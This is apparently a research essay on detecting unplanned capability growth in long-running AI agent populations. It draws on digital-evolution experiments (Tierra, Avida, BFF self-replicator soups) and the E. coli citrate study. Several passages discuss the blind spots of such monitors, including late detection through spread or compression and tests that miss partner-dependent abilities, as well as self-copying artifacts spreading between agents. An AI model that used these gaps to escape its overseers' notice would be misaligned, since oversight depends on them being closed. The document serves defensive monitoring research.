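# Detecting unplanned capability growth in long-running unsupervised agent populations

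## Digital populations, AI agents and the question of unplanned capability

Digital evolution is the study of computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for the computer's resources. It is a branch of artificial life, in which researchers build systems with some of the properties of living things to find out what those properties require. Since the early 1990s, researchers have started populations from a single hand-written program, let them run for thousands of generations, and studied the descendants, some of which could do things that nobody had written into the first program.

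A related problem now arises with AI agents. Developers run agents for long stretches and let them keep notes, rewrite their own tools and pass material to one another. Such a group might start to do something reliably that nobody running it had specified or trained for. If the gain lasts, it is unplanned capability growth. Digital populations are much simpler, and researchers can save every ancestor, so they are a reasonable place to learn when such gains occur and what it takes to detect them.

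### How a digital organism works

A digital organism's genome is a list of instructions, usually 50 to 1,000, that a simulated processor carries out one at a time. In *Avida*, an account of the most widely used platform, Ofria and Wilke follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that evolution needs replication, variation and differences in fitness.

Each program replicates itself. It requests an empty stretch of memory, copies its instructions into it one at a time, and splits the copy off as a new program with its own processor. Variation arises because the experimenter deliberately makes copying unreliable, so a wrong instruction occasionally goes into the copy. Most of these errors cripple the new program or make no difference, but a few help. Differences in fitness arise from competition for limited memory. Once memory is full, each new program replaces an existing one, and the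 version that produces working copies fastest comes to occupy most of the space.

Copying alone does not make programs evolve. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues point out in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (2013) that the computer viruses of the 1980s spread from machine to machine but did not evolve. In 1990 Steen Rasmussen added a faulty copy command to a version of Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated memory. His programs seemed to evolve for a while, but then they began copying code into each other, and according to Ofria and Wilke, no proper self-replicator survived.

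### Tierra

The first successful experiment came a year later, from Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) treats processor time as the equivalent of energy and memory as the equivalent of space. Ray set aside a block of memory for 60,000 instructions, which he called the soup, and put in one 80-instruction program that he had written to debug the simulator. This ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts their addresses to get its length, requests a block of memory that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and issues a command to divide. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813. After about 400,000 executed instructions, the soup holds some 375 programs and is 80 percent full, and programs begin to die.

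Two routines, the slicer and the reaper, serve as most of the programs' environment. The slicer gives each program processor time in turn, in proportion to the program's length raised to a power that Ray could set. A power of 1 gives length no advantage, a higher power favors long programs, and a lower one favors short programs. The reaper removes programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and those whose instructions keep producing errors move up early. Without the reaper, no new programs could be born, because "the creatures would live forever," as Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger.

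Mutation flips one random bit somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed, and one bit in the copies for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also misfire occasionally, for example adding two where they should add one.

Ray designed Tierra's language so that programs could survive this treatment. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops it from running. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. A jump instruction carries a short pattern, and the processor searches outward for the nearest complementary pattern, so code can shift position without breaking every reference to it. Ray also fixed the problem that had killed Rasmussen's population by preventing programs from writing in each other's blocks of memory. Programs can still read and execute the code in those blocks, which made parasites possible. These are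 programs that use a neighbor's copying code.

All of this happens on a simulated computer, partly for safety. Ray thought that programs evolving in real machine code might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. On a virtual machine they are only data. AI agents with access to real files and networks have no such protection unless somebody builds it.

### Avida

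Tierra rewards organisms only for copying themselves. Christoph Adami wanted digital organisms to solve mathematical problems without being told how. After trying this in Tierra in 1992, he built a new platform, Avida, with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown. Each Avida organism has its own processor and memory. By default, no organism can read or write another's genome, so parasites like those in Tierra cannot form.

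An Avida organism can take in numbers, compute with them and output a result. If the output correctly solves a task on the experimenter's list, the organism earns a bonus to its merit, which sets how fast its processor runs relative to the others. Avida checks only the answer, and Ofria and Wilke remark that organisms reach it in a wide variety of ways, some of them surprising to a human reader. The bonus takes effect only after the organism has divided, and the offspring gets it too. Without this delay, a mutant that computed well but never reproduced could take up the processor time and stop replication.

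Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), give the numbers for one set of experiments. Each population began as 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction ancestor, of which 15 instructions did the copying and 35 were filler. Copying went wrong at a rate of 0.0025 per instruction, and each new genome also had a 5 percent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 percent chance of losing one. That comes to 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 expected errors per birth. Runs lasted almost 16,000 generations, counted at the ancestor's pace. The rewarded tasks were nine logic operations on 32-bit numbers. The simplest, such as NOT, which flips every bit, doubled an organism's merit. The hardest, EQU, which marks the positions where two inputs agree, multiplied it by 32. Expected reproductive rate works out as

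fitness = (genome length ÷ instructions executed per offspring) × merit

The ancestor executes 189 instructions to produce an offspring and earns no rewards, so its fitness is 50 ÷ 189, or about 0.26. A mutant of the same length that performs NOT has a merit of 2, so it outcompetes the ancestor as long as the extra computing doesn't double the number of instructions needed to produce an offspring.

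Avida also runs without rewards. All processors then run at the same speed, and the population is much like Tierra's, where Fortuna and colleagues say the only selective pressure was for rapid self-replication and genomes got shorter as a result. The meaning of "unplanned" depends on whether there are rewards. With rewards, someone has decided in advance which abilities count. Nobody specifies how or when an organism will evolve EQU, but EQU is one of the rewarded abilities, so on a strict reading it is not unplanned. Any new ability that evolves without rewards is unplanned, though selection will keep only those that help with copying. The experimenter still influences selection in that case, because the slicer's exponent determines whether smaller genomes have an advantage. AI agents are mostly closer to the rewarded case, because people give them tasks and keep what works. The concern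 is that they may develop other abilities alongside the ones people selected for.

### Open-ended evolution

Ray wanted his programs to evolve "structures or processes that were not designed-in or preconceived by the creator", and he made the capacity for open-ended evolution part of his definition of life. In *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), the report of a workshop in York, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues loosely define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing new organisms and does not settle into a state where only minor variation remains.

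Researchers agree more on the signs of open-ended evolution than on its causes. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report a good deal of consensus on two hallmarks. The first is ongoing adaptive novelty, which includes new useful traits, kinds of organism and kinds of interaction. The second is ongoing growth of complexity, either in the organisms or in how they interact. For organisms, Taylor and colleagues consider the most complex one rather than the average. Interactions can grow more complex even if the organisms don't, as when a food web gains more links while its species stay the same. Because both hallmarks must be ongoing, a single new adaptation or one organism's gain in complexity doesn't qualify.

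Researchers still disagree about whether a system needs both hallmarks. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes one camp for whom continual novelty is enough and another that also requires complexity to grow without a preset limit, and so must say how to measure complexity. At York, Wolfgang Banzhaf took the first position because he argued that a finite universe cannot support unlimited levels of complexity. Alastair Channon was wary of including complexity in the definition because nobody could then ask whether open-ended evolution causes it. But he also thought endless novelty alone was too easy a criterion to meet. If longer bit strings always win, for example, the strings will keep getting longer, and each one is technically a new adaptation. He therefore wanted evidence that adaptive success accumulates, which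 statistics of evolutionary activity (roughly, how long components persist) are meant to provide.

A further, serious difficulty for anyone building a detector is that novelty can fall outside every class the researchers defined in advance. Taylor and colleagues distinguish this kind from novelty within a predefined class, which researchers can count. Many of the systems discussed at York showed the countable kind, but it was unclear whether they also showed the other. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of populations of language-model agents, criticizes most definitions on the same grounds, because they require researchers to choose in advance what to track, while open-ended systems produce novelty in directions nobody can fully anticipate.

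Nearly all of this work comes from people who wanted growth and had trouble getting it. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) lists the usual symptoms of failure, including a population that has stopped changing and complexity that has stopped rising. Tierra had these symptoms, and according to Taylor and colleagues, each run eventually reached a stasis in which only neutral variants appeared, ones no better or worse at reproducing. In the 2024 special issue, Bedau still described a relative lack of exemplary systems.

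A researcher who announces open-ended evolution has good reason to use tests that are hard to pass, because a false alarm is the mistake they have most to fear. Someone monitoring AI agents has more to fear from missing a change, and a change far short of open-endedness would justify a warning. For example, a population that gains one new ability and never changes again fails the York definition, but that ability could still matter a great deal.

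### AI agents as a population

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a code interpreter or a web browser, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. An agent population is a set of such agents that keep running, retain state and interact or share material. An artifact is anything an agent writes and later reuses. This can be a memory, a file describing a skill or a change to its own code. Artifacts work roughly like a genome because they persist and vary, and other agents may copy the useful ones. But a language model starts with many abilities from training, some of which nobody has looked for, whereas Avida's ancestor can only copy itself. Agents also edit their artifacts in response to what just happened, while digital organisms change through random errors, and an agent can pass something on without reproducing. Some agent populations have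 no assigned task. The one in *TerraLingua* runs without preset objectives, which makes it closer to Tierra than to Avida.

### Behavior, capability and spread

Someone watching either kind of population could see a change in behavior, a new capability, or the spread of one of these. Behavior is what a system happens to do. A capability is something it can reliably do when the situation calls for it. Spread is how much of the population has the behavior or capability.

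A change in behavior is easy to mistake for a change in capability. An agent that starts writing longer notes may not be able to do anything new, and another agent may have had an ability for weeks without any occasion to use it. The distinction is unusually clear for the operations rewarded in Avida, because the output has to be right in all 32 bits, and a random string would match a given answer about once in four billion tries. Few things that an AI agent does can be checked that reliably.

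So finding a capability usually means testing for it. Avida has a test environment that runs a single organism apart from the population, which lets a researcher measure what it can do without disturbing the others. Ofria and Wilke acknowledge that this environment does not properly reflect limited resources and leaves out interactions with other organisms. Omitting interactions can hide abilities. For example, a 45-instruction parasite that Ray studied cannot copy itself alone but can when a host is within reach. The counterpart for agents is a frozen system, a saved version of an agent with all its artifacts held fixed for testing. Testing it alone would likewise miss any ability that takes two agents to exercise.

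Spread is easier to measure, but it is a late sign of a new ability. One version of Ray's record-keeping software saved a new genotype only once it had replicated twice. At their usual setting, Avida's statistics on the living population leave out any genotype that has never reached three organisms. These filters are sensible because broken mutants constantly appear and vanish, but they also miss an ability that exists in only one organism. Spread can also give false alarms, because a variant may become common by chance without being able to do anything its rivals can't.

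A monitor therefore faces two questions. The first is when new capability appears in a population that nobody is attending to. In Ray's longest runs, with the slicer set so that length gave no advantage, programs of 80-odd instructions dominated the soup for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another 1 or 2 million, programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions had replaced them, so a quiet stretch is a poor basis for extrapolation. Because length is not capability, this record alone doesn't show whether the long programs could do anything new. The second question is what measurement would reveal new capability, and how long after it appeared.

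## How self-copying programs appear and take over

Tierra and Avida both start from an ancestor that a person wrote, so neither can show where a population's first self-copying program comes from. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started from random bytes, with no goal or reward. In many of the runs, self-copying programs appeared and filled the memory. Two years later, some of the same researchers re-examined the system with a better detector and came to doubt their first explanation.

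### The BFF soup

The main experiments use BFF, an extension of a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. A program is a tape of 64 bytes with two movable heads. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Four move the heads, two increase or decrease the byte under a head by one, two copy a byte from one head to the other, and two mark the start and end of a loop. The interpreter skips all other values. Instructions and data share the tape, so a running program can rewrite itself.

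A soup holds 131,072 of these programs, all random at the start. The average program therefore contains 64 × 10/256 = 2.5 instructions and does very little when it runs. In each epoch the simulator picks random pairs, joins each pair end to end into a 128-byte tape, and runs the tape from its first byte until the code ends or the interpreter has read 8,192 characters. Then it cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup. The simulator never adds or removes a program. Bytes change only when running code overwrites them or background mutation changes them, at a default rate of 0.024 percent.

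A self-replicator, in the simplest case, is a program S that writes itself over whatever program F sits to its right:

S + F → 2S

S spreads because each such meeting leaves two copies of it where there was one, even though nothing in the rules favors it. One replicator from these runs is a short loop that copies a byte, moves both heads and repeats. It writes its copy backwards, but the copy is identical to the original because the code is a palindrome.

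Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) point out in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that these programs copy only a description of themselves. The interpreter supplies the machinery that carries out the description, whereas the self-reproducing automaton John von Neumann designed in the 1940s also built a copy of its own machinery. Copying a description may well be enough in agent populations, because the language model already supplies the machinery. A skill file can therefore spread as soon as agents copy its text.

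### Detecting a takeover by compression

Finding a replicator by inspecting programs is hard. It is usually much shorter than 64 bytes, it may copy itself to a shifted position, and it may work only as part of a set of programs that produce one another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore measured the soup as a whole, with a quantity they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = Shannon entropy of the bytes − (Kolmogorov complexity ÷ length)

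Shannon entropy here measures how evenly the soup uses the 256 byte values, ignoring their order, and its maximum is 8 bits per byte. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that would output the whole soup. No algorithm can compute it in general, so the researchers instead used the soup's compressed size from an ordinary text compressor.

In a random soup, the Shannon entropy is 8 bits per byte and the compressor saves nothing, so the difference is about 0. If a program of 64 distinct bytes has copied itself over the entire soup, the Shannon entropy is log₂ 64 = 6 bits per byte. The compressor has to store the program only once, so the compressed size is close to 0 bits per byte and the difference is close to 6. A soup of all zeros also compresses to almost nothing, but its Shannon entropy is 0, so the difference is 0. Compressed size alone would barely distinguish this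 soup from one full of replicators.

The compressor has to work on the whole population because the repetition is between programs. For the same reason, the measure can't detect a single replicator, which takes up 64 of 8.4 million bytes. When the researchers compared mutation rates, they dated each transition to the epoch when high-order entropy reached 1, by which time copies were already common.

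To look further back, the researchers gave every byte a tracer recording when and where it entered the soup. Copying a byte copies its tracer. Without a takeover, the number of distinct tracers drifts down from about 8 million to about 3 million. In a takeover, it drops suddenly, at the same time as high-order entropy jumps. In one run, the researchers used the tracers to trace the first replicator to a particular tape at around epoch 2,355. That replicator didn't tolerate zero bytes. Zeros then poisoned the soup for a period, and the replicators that finally took over belonged to a new family.

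### How often it happened, and the controls

Out of 1,000 runs with the same settings, 40 percent had a takeover within 16,000 epochs. A few had one almost immediately.

Replicators already present in the starting bytes probably explain only a small share of takeovers. The researchers ran 1,000 fresh soups for only 128 epochs, long enough for a replicator that was there from the start to spread, and three had a takeover. This understates how many soups contained a replicator, because a lone one often disappears. About half the time it lands on the right-hand side of its pair, where the code on the left may destroy it. When the researchers planted one working replicator in each soup, only 22 percent of soups had a takeover within 128 epochs. At that rate, three takeovers would suggest that about 14 soups in 1,000 had a replicator early on, still far short of 40 percent.

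Mutation was not necessary either. Takeovers were about as frequent with it switched off, and they still occurred in about half the runs when the sequence of pairings was also fixed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, not simply because of lucky starting bytes or mutation.

Whether replicators take over depends heavily on the programming language. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no run had a takeover. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and even a variant that allows a 25-byte replicator never produced one spontaneously. But when the researchers planted a replicator in either version of SUBLEQ, it often took over quickly. So a population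 that never produces a replicator may still be easy for one to take over.

How quickly a self-copying program takes over after it appears depends on which programs can interact. If any program can interact with any other, a successful replicator typically makes up half the population after about log n steps, where n is the number of programs. On a square grid where programs interact only with near neighbors, the time grows with √n. A skill library open to every agent resembles the first case, so a monitor would have less time between a new artifact's first success and its spread.

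Agüera y Arcas makes a stronger causal claim in Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of his book on intelligence. He writes that short, unreliable replicators exist well before the visible takeover and merge into larger ones, and that this process is a far more important source of novelty than random mutation. He also reports that computation rises steadily during the quiet period. If that holds generally, it would be a useful early sign, although it indicates activity rather than any particular ability.

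### Testing one program at a time

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, put this kind of explanation to the test. Versari and Agüera y Arcas are authors of both papers. The new work depends on a detector that examines a single program, whether or not it has spread:

1. Put the program in the left half of a 128-byte tape, fill the right half with random bytes, and run the tape.
2. Discard the left half, move the right half into its place, add fresh random bytes on the right, and run again. Continue until there have been five runs.
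3. Do all of this nine times, with different random bytes each time.
4. Across the nine final left halves, count the positions where at least three match the original program.
5. Across the nine final right halves, count the positions where at least three agree with one another.
6. Take the lower count, which lies between 0 and 64. A program that scores 48 or more is a self-replicator.

A program that doesn't copy itself disappears at step 2, because the procedure keeps only the right half, leaving noise. Three of nine random bytes will agree at only about one position in 800, so noise scores close to 0. The number of runs must be odd because some replicators reverse themselves every time they copy. After five runs, the left half is a fourth-generation copy, so it is back in its original order.

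The threshold is below 64 because a replicator can leave unused bytes uncopied. Knierim and colleagues call 48 somewhat arbitrary and report similar results for any threshold from about 20 upwards. They also describe a false positive, a program of alternating byte values that shifts by two positions with every copy. It scores very high because most of it looks the same after the shift, but after enough generations the shift destroys its copying code. The detector would miss a program that can copy itself only beside a particular partner, because the test always pairs programs with noise. Ray's parasites, which need a host, would fail a test of this kind.

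### How fast chance finds a replicator

With this detector, the researchers could measure how soon a replicator appears when programs never interact. The 2024 method couldn't have done this because it detects replicators only after they take over, and they can't spread without interaction.

The interacting system needed 2.5 million interactions on average to produce its first replicator. That amounts to testing about 5 million programs, because each interaction can change both programs and so counts as two tests. The most naive kind of random search, drawing fresh programs with every byte value equally likely, took 29 million programs, about six times as many.

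But only a small share of byte values are instructions, and it's easy to sample them more often. When the researchers made each byte an instruction half the time, the number of programs tested fell to 450,000. Adding the value 64 to the instruction group reduced it to 94,000, because that value makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly one program length apart. The paper describes this last method as roughly 25 times more efficient than BFF, but that figure matches the 2.5 million interactions. Using the paper's count of programs tested, the ratio is about 53.

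One could object that drawing a whole new program changes far more bytes than an interaction does. Knierim and colleagues therefore also let programs drift, changing only a small fraction of bytes between tests. They tried a further distribution as well, using the frequencies with which BFF itself writes each byte value shortly before a takeover. These are the numbers of programs tested per replicator found, to compare with 5 million for the interacting system:

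| Bytes changed between tests | All values equally likely | BFF's own frequencies | Half instructions | Half instructions or 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 200 | 950 million | 35 million | 7.9 million | 1.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | 440 million | 19 million | 4.1 million | 990,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 million | 10 million | 2.1 million | 520,000 |
| All | 29 million | 1.7 million | 450,000 | 94,000 |

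In the paper's main dialect, an interaction before a takeover changes between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 bytes. At those rates, drift with BFF's own byte frequencies needs 10 to 19 million programs, two to four times as many as the interacting system. Drift needs fewer programs than interaction only when it uses distributions that people designed from their knowledge of the language. These results support the paper's conclusion that suitably tuned mutation is at least as good as interaction at finding replicators, but they don't show that interaction contributes nothing.

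Years earlier, researchers had measured how often random Avida programs can copy themselves. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports 58 self-replicators among a billion random programs of 15 instructions, and examines how local conditions could raise those odds. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) covers all 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions, the shortest length at which any Avida program can copy itself. Of these, 914 are replicators, or one in 228 million, and they fall into 13 main clusters.

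The same problem will come up with agents. Suppose agents that share notes start solving a kind of task that none of them could solve before. To credit the sharing, one would have to know how often separate agents come to solve it, given as many attempts and as much change to their artifacts. The choice of baseline also matters, since interaction in BFF looks like a good search method against uniform bytes and a poor one against well-chosen bytes. (A neutral shadow, a parallel population with survivors picked at random, is a baseline for a different claim, that a component persists because it is useful.)

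### Appearance without takeover

Knierim and colleagues also tested mergers directly. They define a merger as a copy of two or more consecutive bytes that no earlier step had copied together. Mergers build on earlier mergers, forming a tree. A merger's depth is its level in that tree, and its width is the number of distinct parents that went into it. The researchers limited either depth or width, canceling any interaction that would have exceeded the limit and putting both programs back unchanged.

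Replicators still appeared, and a limit as low as 2 only slowed their appearance somewhat. The strictest limit forbids copying altogether, so code can change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, yet replicators had appeared in 40 percent of runs after 50 million epochs. The limits did prevent replicators from taking over. Under the strictest limit they could not take over, because the rule cancels the copying by which they would spread.

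Someone who measured only compression would have found no replicators in these soups and could easily have concluded that replicators can't arise without mergers. The researchers still think biology makes powerful use of recombination, but no longer consider BFF's interactions a good model of it.

A monitor would need both the direct test and compression. The direct test detects a replicator while there is only one, but it takes 45 runs per program and requires someone to decide in advance to look for self-copying. Compression works without knowing what is spreading, but only after something has spread.

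### When copying and problem-solving arise together

Self-copying is only one of the abilities agents have. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied whether initially random programs can come to both copy themselves and solve problems. They used 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of the Z80, an 8-bit processor from the 1970s with no multiplication instruction. The programs occupied 32 niches, each with its own polynomial to compute, such as 2n or n² + n.

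The designers built in selection here. Before an interaction, the simulator runs a program alone on three inputs to test whether it solves its polynomial. If it gets all three right, it interacts with probability 1, minus a penalty for long running times. If it fails, the probability is 0.3. Interactions work as they do in BFF, so passing the test doesn't copy the program, but only gives it more chances to run beside a neighbor. Strictly speaking, the designers planned for programs to solve polynomials but not to copy themselves.

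Over a million epochs, the same programs consistently developed the ability to copy themselves and to solve polynomials. The first replicators to spread were chains of load and push instructions that filled all 32 bytes, leaving no room for arithmetic, and the number of solved polynomials fell as they spread. Anyone monitoring only the task scores would have recorded a decline while self-copying was taking over. Later, replicators built around a block-copy instruction replaced them. These need only a few bytes, and the number of solved polynomials recovered and then grew.

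Rewarding programs for performing tasks sped up changes in how they copied themselves, even though the researchers did not reward copying ability. Block-copy replicators also took over when the researchers removed the tasks, but more slowly, even though every program then interacted with probability 1. When the researchers disabled the most convenient copying instructions, a more complicated copying loop emerged. It consistently took over when there were tasks, but without them the takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

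Having to evolve copying made the programs worse at the tasks. In a control where the simulator did the copying, an average of over 96 percent of runs solved each quadratic, compared with 50 to 60 percent when copying had to evolve. For cubics, the rates were 21 to 31 percent in the control and 4 to 7 percent when copying had to evolve. This is probably because the control programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic and the simulator never made copying errors.

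*Tapes Together Strong* (2026) reports that self-copying programs also arise from random ones under a different kind of selection pressure, where running, interacting and copying all draw on one energy budget. The programs settle on strategies that don't destroy their partners, even when they have to earn energy by solving tasks together.

The difference between appearance and takeover also matters for the polynomial results. Cicala and colleagues count a polynomial as solved once at least 10 percent of the programs in its niche, or 1,639 of them, compute it correctly for all 16 possible inputs. The first program to compute it correctly could have existed well before then, or in a run where the polynomial never counted as solved. In a separate experiment, where all the niches went through a sequence of polynomials together, the researchers required only one program that solved the current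 polynomial. They checked every 1,000 epochs and moved on if they found one.

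## How a complex capability builds up before it shows

The polynomial experiments recorded when a working program was present, but not how it had come to work. Avida can save every ancestor, so researchers can trace how a program evolved. Lenski and colleagues did this for EQU, the hardest of the nine logic functions they rewarded. EQU appeared in a single birth, but it depended on changes that had built up over thousands of generations, some of which were harmful when they first occurred.

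### The nine functions

Only one of the 26 instructions in these experiments, nand, performs logic. It compares two 32-bit strings and returns 0 wherever both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. An organism has to build all the other logic functions out of nand operations. Performing a function that takes at least n of them multiplies the organism's merit by 2ⁿ, but only the first time.

| Function | Output is 1 where | Fewest nand operations | Merit multiplied by |
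| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | one input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | one input is 1 and the other is 0, in a fixed order | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs agree | 5 | 32 |

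With inputs A and B, one way to compute EQU is:

1. N = A nand B
2. P = A nand N
3. Q = B nand N
4. X = P nand Q, which is XOR
5. EQU = X nand X

The organism must also read both inputs, store A, B and N until it has finished with them, and output the result. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand has 19 instructions and can't copy itself. The ancestor is a long way from this, since no single mutation lets it perform even NOT or NAND.

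### 111 steps to EQU

Lenski and colleagues studied one population that had evolved EQU, tracing the most common genome at the end of the run back to the ancestor. They counted a step each time an offspring's genome differed from its parent's. The lineage had 344 steps, and EQU first appeared at step 111, a little over a quarter of the way through the run. Of these 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Thirteen of the helpful steps added a function that the parent couldn't perform, and six of those replaced a simpler function with a more complex one.

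Step 111 was a single mutation. To find out what else EQU depended on, the researchers ran a knockout test on the first organism that could perform it. They replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with one that does nothing, and checked which functions the altered program had lost. Replacing any one of 35 instructions eliminated EQU. Eight of those 35 came from the ancestor and 27 had evolved. All but one of the 27 had appeared before step 111, so 34 of the 35 necessary instructions were present before the lineage could perform EQU.

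Selection favored many of these parts independently of EQU, because 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. But when functions share parts, a change that adds one function can break another. The mutation that produced EQU destroyed AND, and the lineage didn't perform all nine functions until step 306.

A knockout test can undercount the instructions a capability uses, which matters because researchers also use such counts to measure complexity. When tested by removing one instruction at a time, an organism from another population seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, two fewer than the hand-written program. The test didn't expose every instruction it used because some of its code was redundant.

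### Harmful stepping stones

The mutation at step 110 knocked out NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome, and the mutation that produced EQU arose in it. When the researchers reversed the step-110 mutation in the first EQU organism, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation was necessary for EQU, at least in that genome. Going by the rewards alone, step 111 multiplied merit by 32 for EQU and divided it by 4 for the loss of AND, an eightfold gain that more than made up for the loss at step 110.

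Twenty-three populations evolved EQU, and in five of them the mutation just before EQU was harmful. Reversing it eliminated EQU in three of the five. These tests went back only one step, so they would have missed any earlier harmful mutation that EQU depended on.

Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, find this less surprising than it may look. Suppose a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction s. Its descendants last about 1/s generations, and during that time a second mutation, which is beneficial in combination with the first, arises at rate μ₂. The population then acquires such pairs at a rate of roughly

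μ₁ × μ₂ ÷ s

compared with about μ₁ for a single helpful mutation. A mutation that halves fitness has about two generations to be rescued. Avida's mutation rate is high enough for this to happen fairly often, whereas in most living things the rate at any one site is too low. AI agents could be closer to Avida here, or beyond it, because an agent can change several parts of an artifact in one edit and so skip the harmful intermediate altogether.

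*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) describes a later experiment that didn't allow harmful mutations. Those populations ended up less fit than unrestricted ones. Covert wrote afterwards that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will turn out to be useful. A developer who undid every change that lowered an agent's score would probably also close off some routes to new abilities. Many would remain open, since 18 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU had no harmful mutation immediately before it.

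### Fifty identical starts

The case study was one of 50 populations that began with the same ancestor under the same conditions and differed only in their random numbers. Twenty-seven of them never evolved EQU. Among the 23 that did, it first appeared anywhere between step 51 and step 721, although in principle 16 mutations would have been enough.

Lenski and colleagues call the mutations that separate the first EQU organism from its parent pivotal. Nineteen populations had one pivotal mutation, and the other four had two at once. These mutations included substitutions, insertions, deletions and a small duplication, and the substitutions alone introduced ten different instructions. The resulting programs needed between 17 and 43 instructions to perform EQU, with a median of 28. So there was no particular mutation to watch for. In all 23 populations, the parent could already perform at least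 four of eight simpler functions, and typically seven, but each of the eight was missing from at least one parent.

The researchers tested whether any simpler function was essential by no longer rewarding one or two of them at a time. They ran ten populations under each of the 36 possible reward schemes, 8 that left out one function and 28 that left out two. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34 percent). When all nine functions earned rewards, it evolved in 46 percent of populations, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

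Then they rewarded only EQU, and none of 50 populations evolved it. These populations produced more genomes, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be smaller and they reproduced faster. The result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent, far below 46 percent. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not favor keeping the parts that EQU is built from.

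Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they biased the experiment by rewarding a convenient series of intermediate functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, so the experiment tested the right thing. The objection is also useful to someone running AI agents, because a set of tasks graded from easy to hard may prepare agents for an ability beyond the hardest task, even if no single task is necessary for it.

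### Bacteria that began to eat citrate

Everyone involved in the EQU experiments knew which ability to look for, but in a long-running experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, an ability appeared that nobody had deliberately selected for. Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations in 1988 and has grown them in flasks with a little glucose ever since. The liquid also contains plenty of citrate, an additive that *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. In *Evolution of Novelty*, on the experiment's website, Lenski writes that he chose this environment to be as simple as possible, which should have limited the opportunity for new functions. After about 31,500 generations, some bacteria in one population could eat the citrate.

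The change may have required one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations may have made it more likely. Zachary Blount, then a doctoral student in Lenski's laboratory, could test which explanation was right because the laboratory regularly freezes samples that it can later revive. In a replay experiment, researchers restart evolution many times from saved ancestors of different ages. If the ability depended only on one rare mutation, old and recent ancestors should produce it equally often.

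*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. In total, the replays used 270 clones, each grown from a single saved cell. Thirteen produced citrate eaters, and all thirteen dated from generation 20,000 or later, according to *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012). The population had been able to evolve this ability for perhaps 10,000 generations before it did.

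Blount and colleagues divide the history into three stages. Potentiation covers the earlier changes that brought the ability within reach of a mutation. Actualization is the mutation that first produced the ability. It duplicated a stretch of DNA, putting a normally silent gene for transporting citrate next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present. Refinement covers the later changes that improved the ability, beginning with extra copies of the same stretch.

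To test how much the genetic background mattered, the researchers put many copies of the new gene arrangement into the original ancestor and into bacteria from three later branches of the population. All four could then grow on citrate, but the ancestor and two of the branches grew poorly. The third branch, where citrate eating had evolved, grew much better. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies one of the preparatory mutations, which helped the bacteria grow on acetate and also helped the weak early form of citrate eating avoid extinction.

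That early form was very weak. When Blount and colleagues rebuilt it, the bacteria took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, though the experiment moves them to a fresh flask every day. Their advantage was only 1 percent. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that citrate eaters made up 0.5 percent of the population at generation 31,500 and rose to 19 percent within the next 1,000 generations, then fell back. They took over only after generation 33,000, when the population grew several times larger. At the experiment's pace of about 2,200 generations a year, someone checking only the flask's cloudiness would have noticed the new ability about eight months late.

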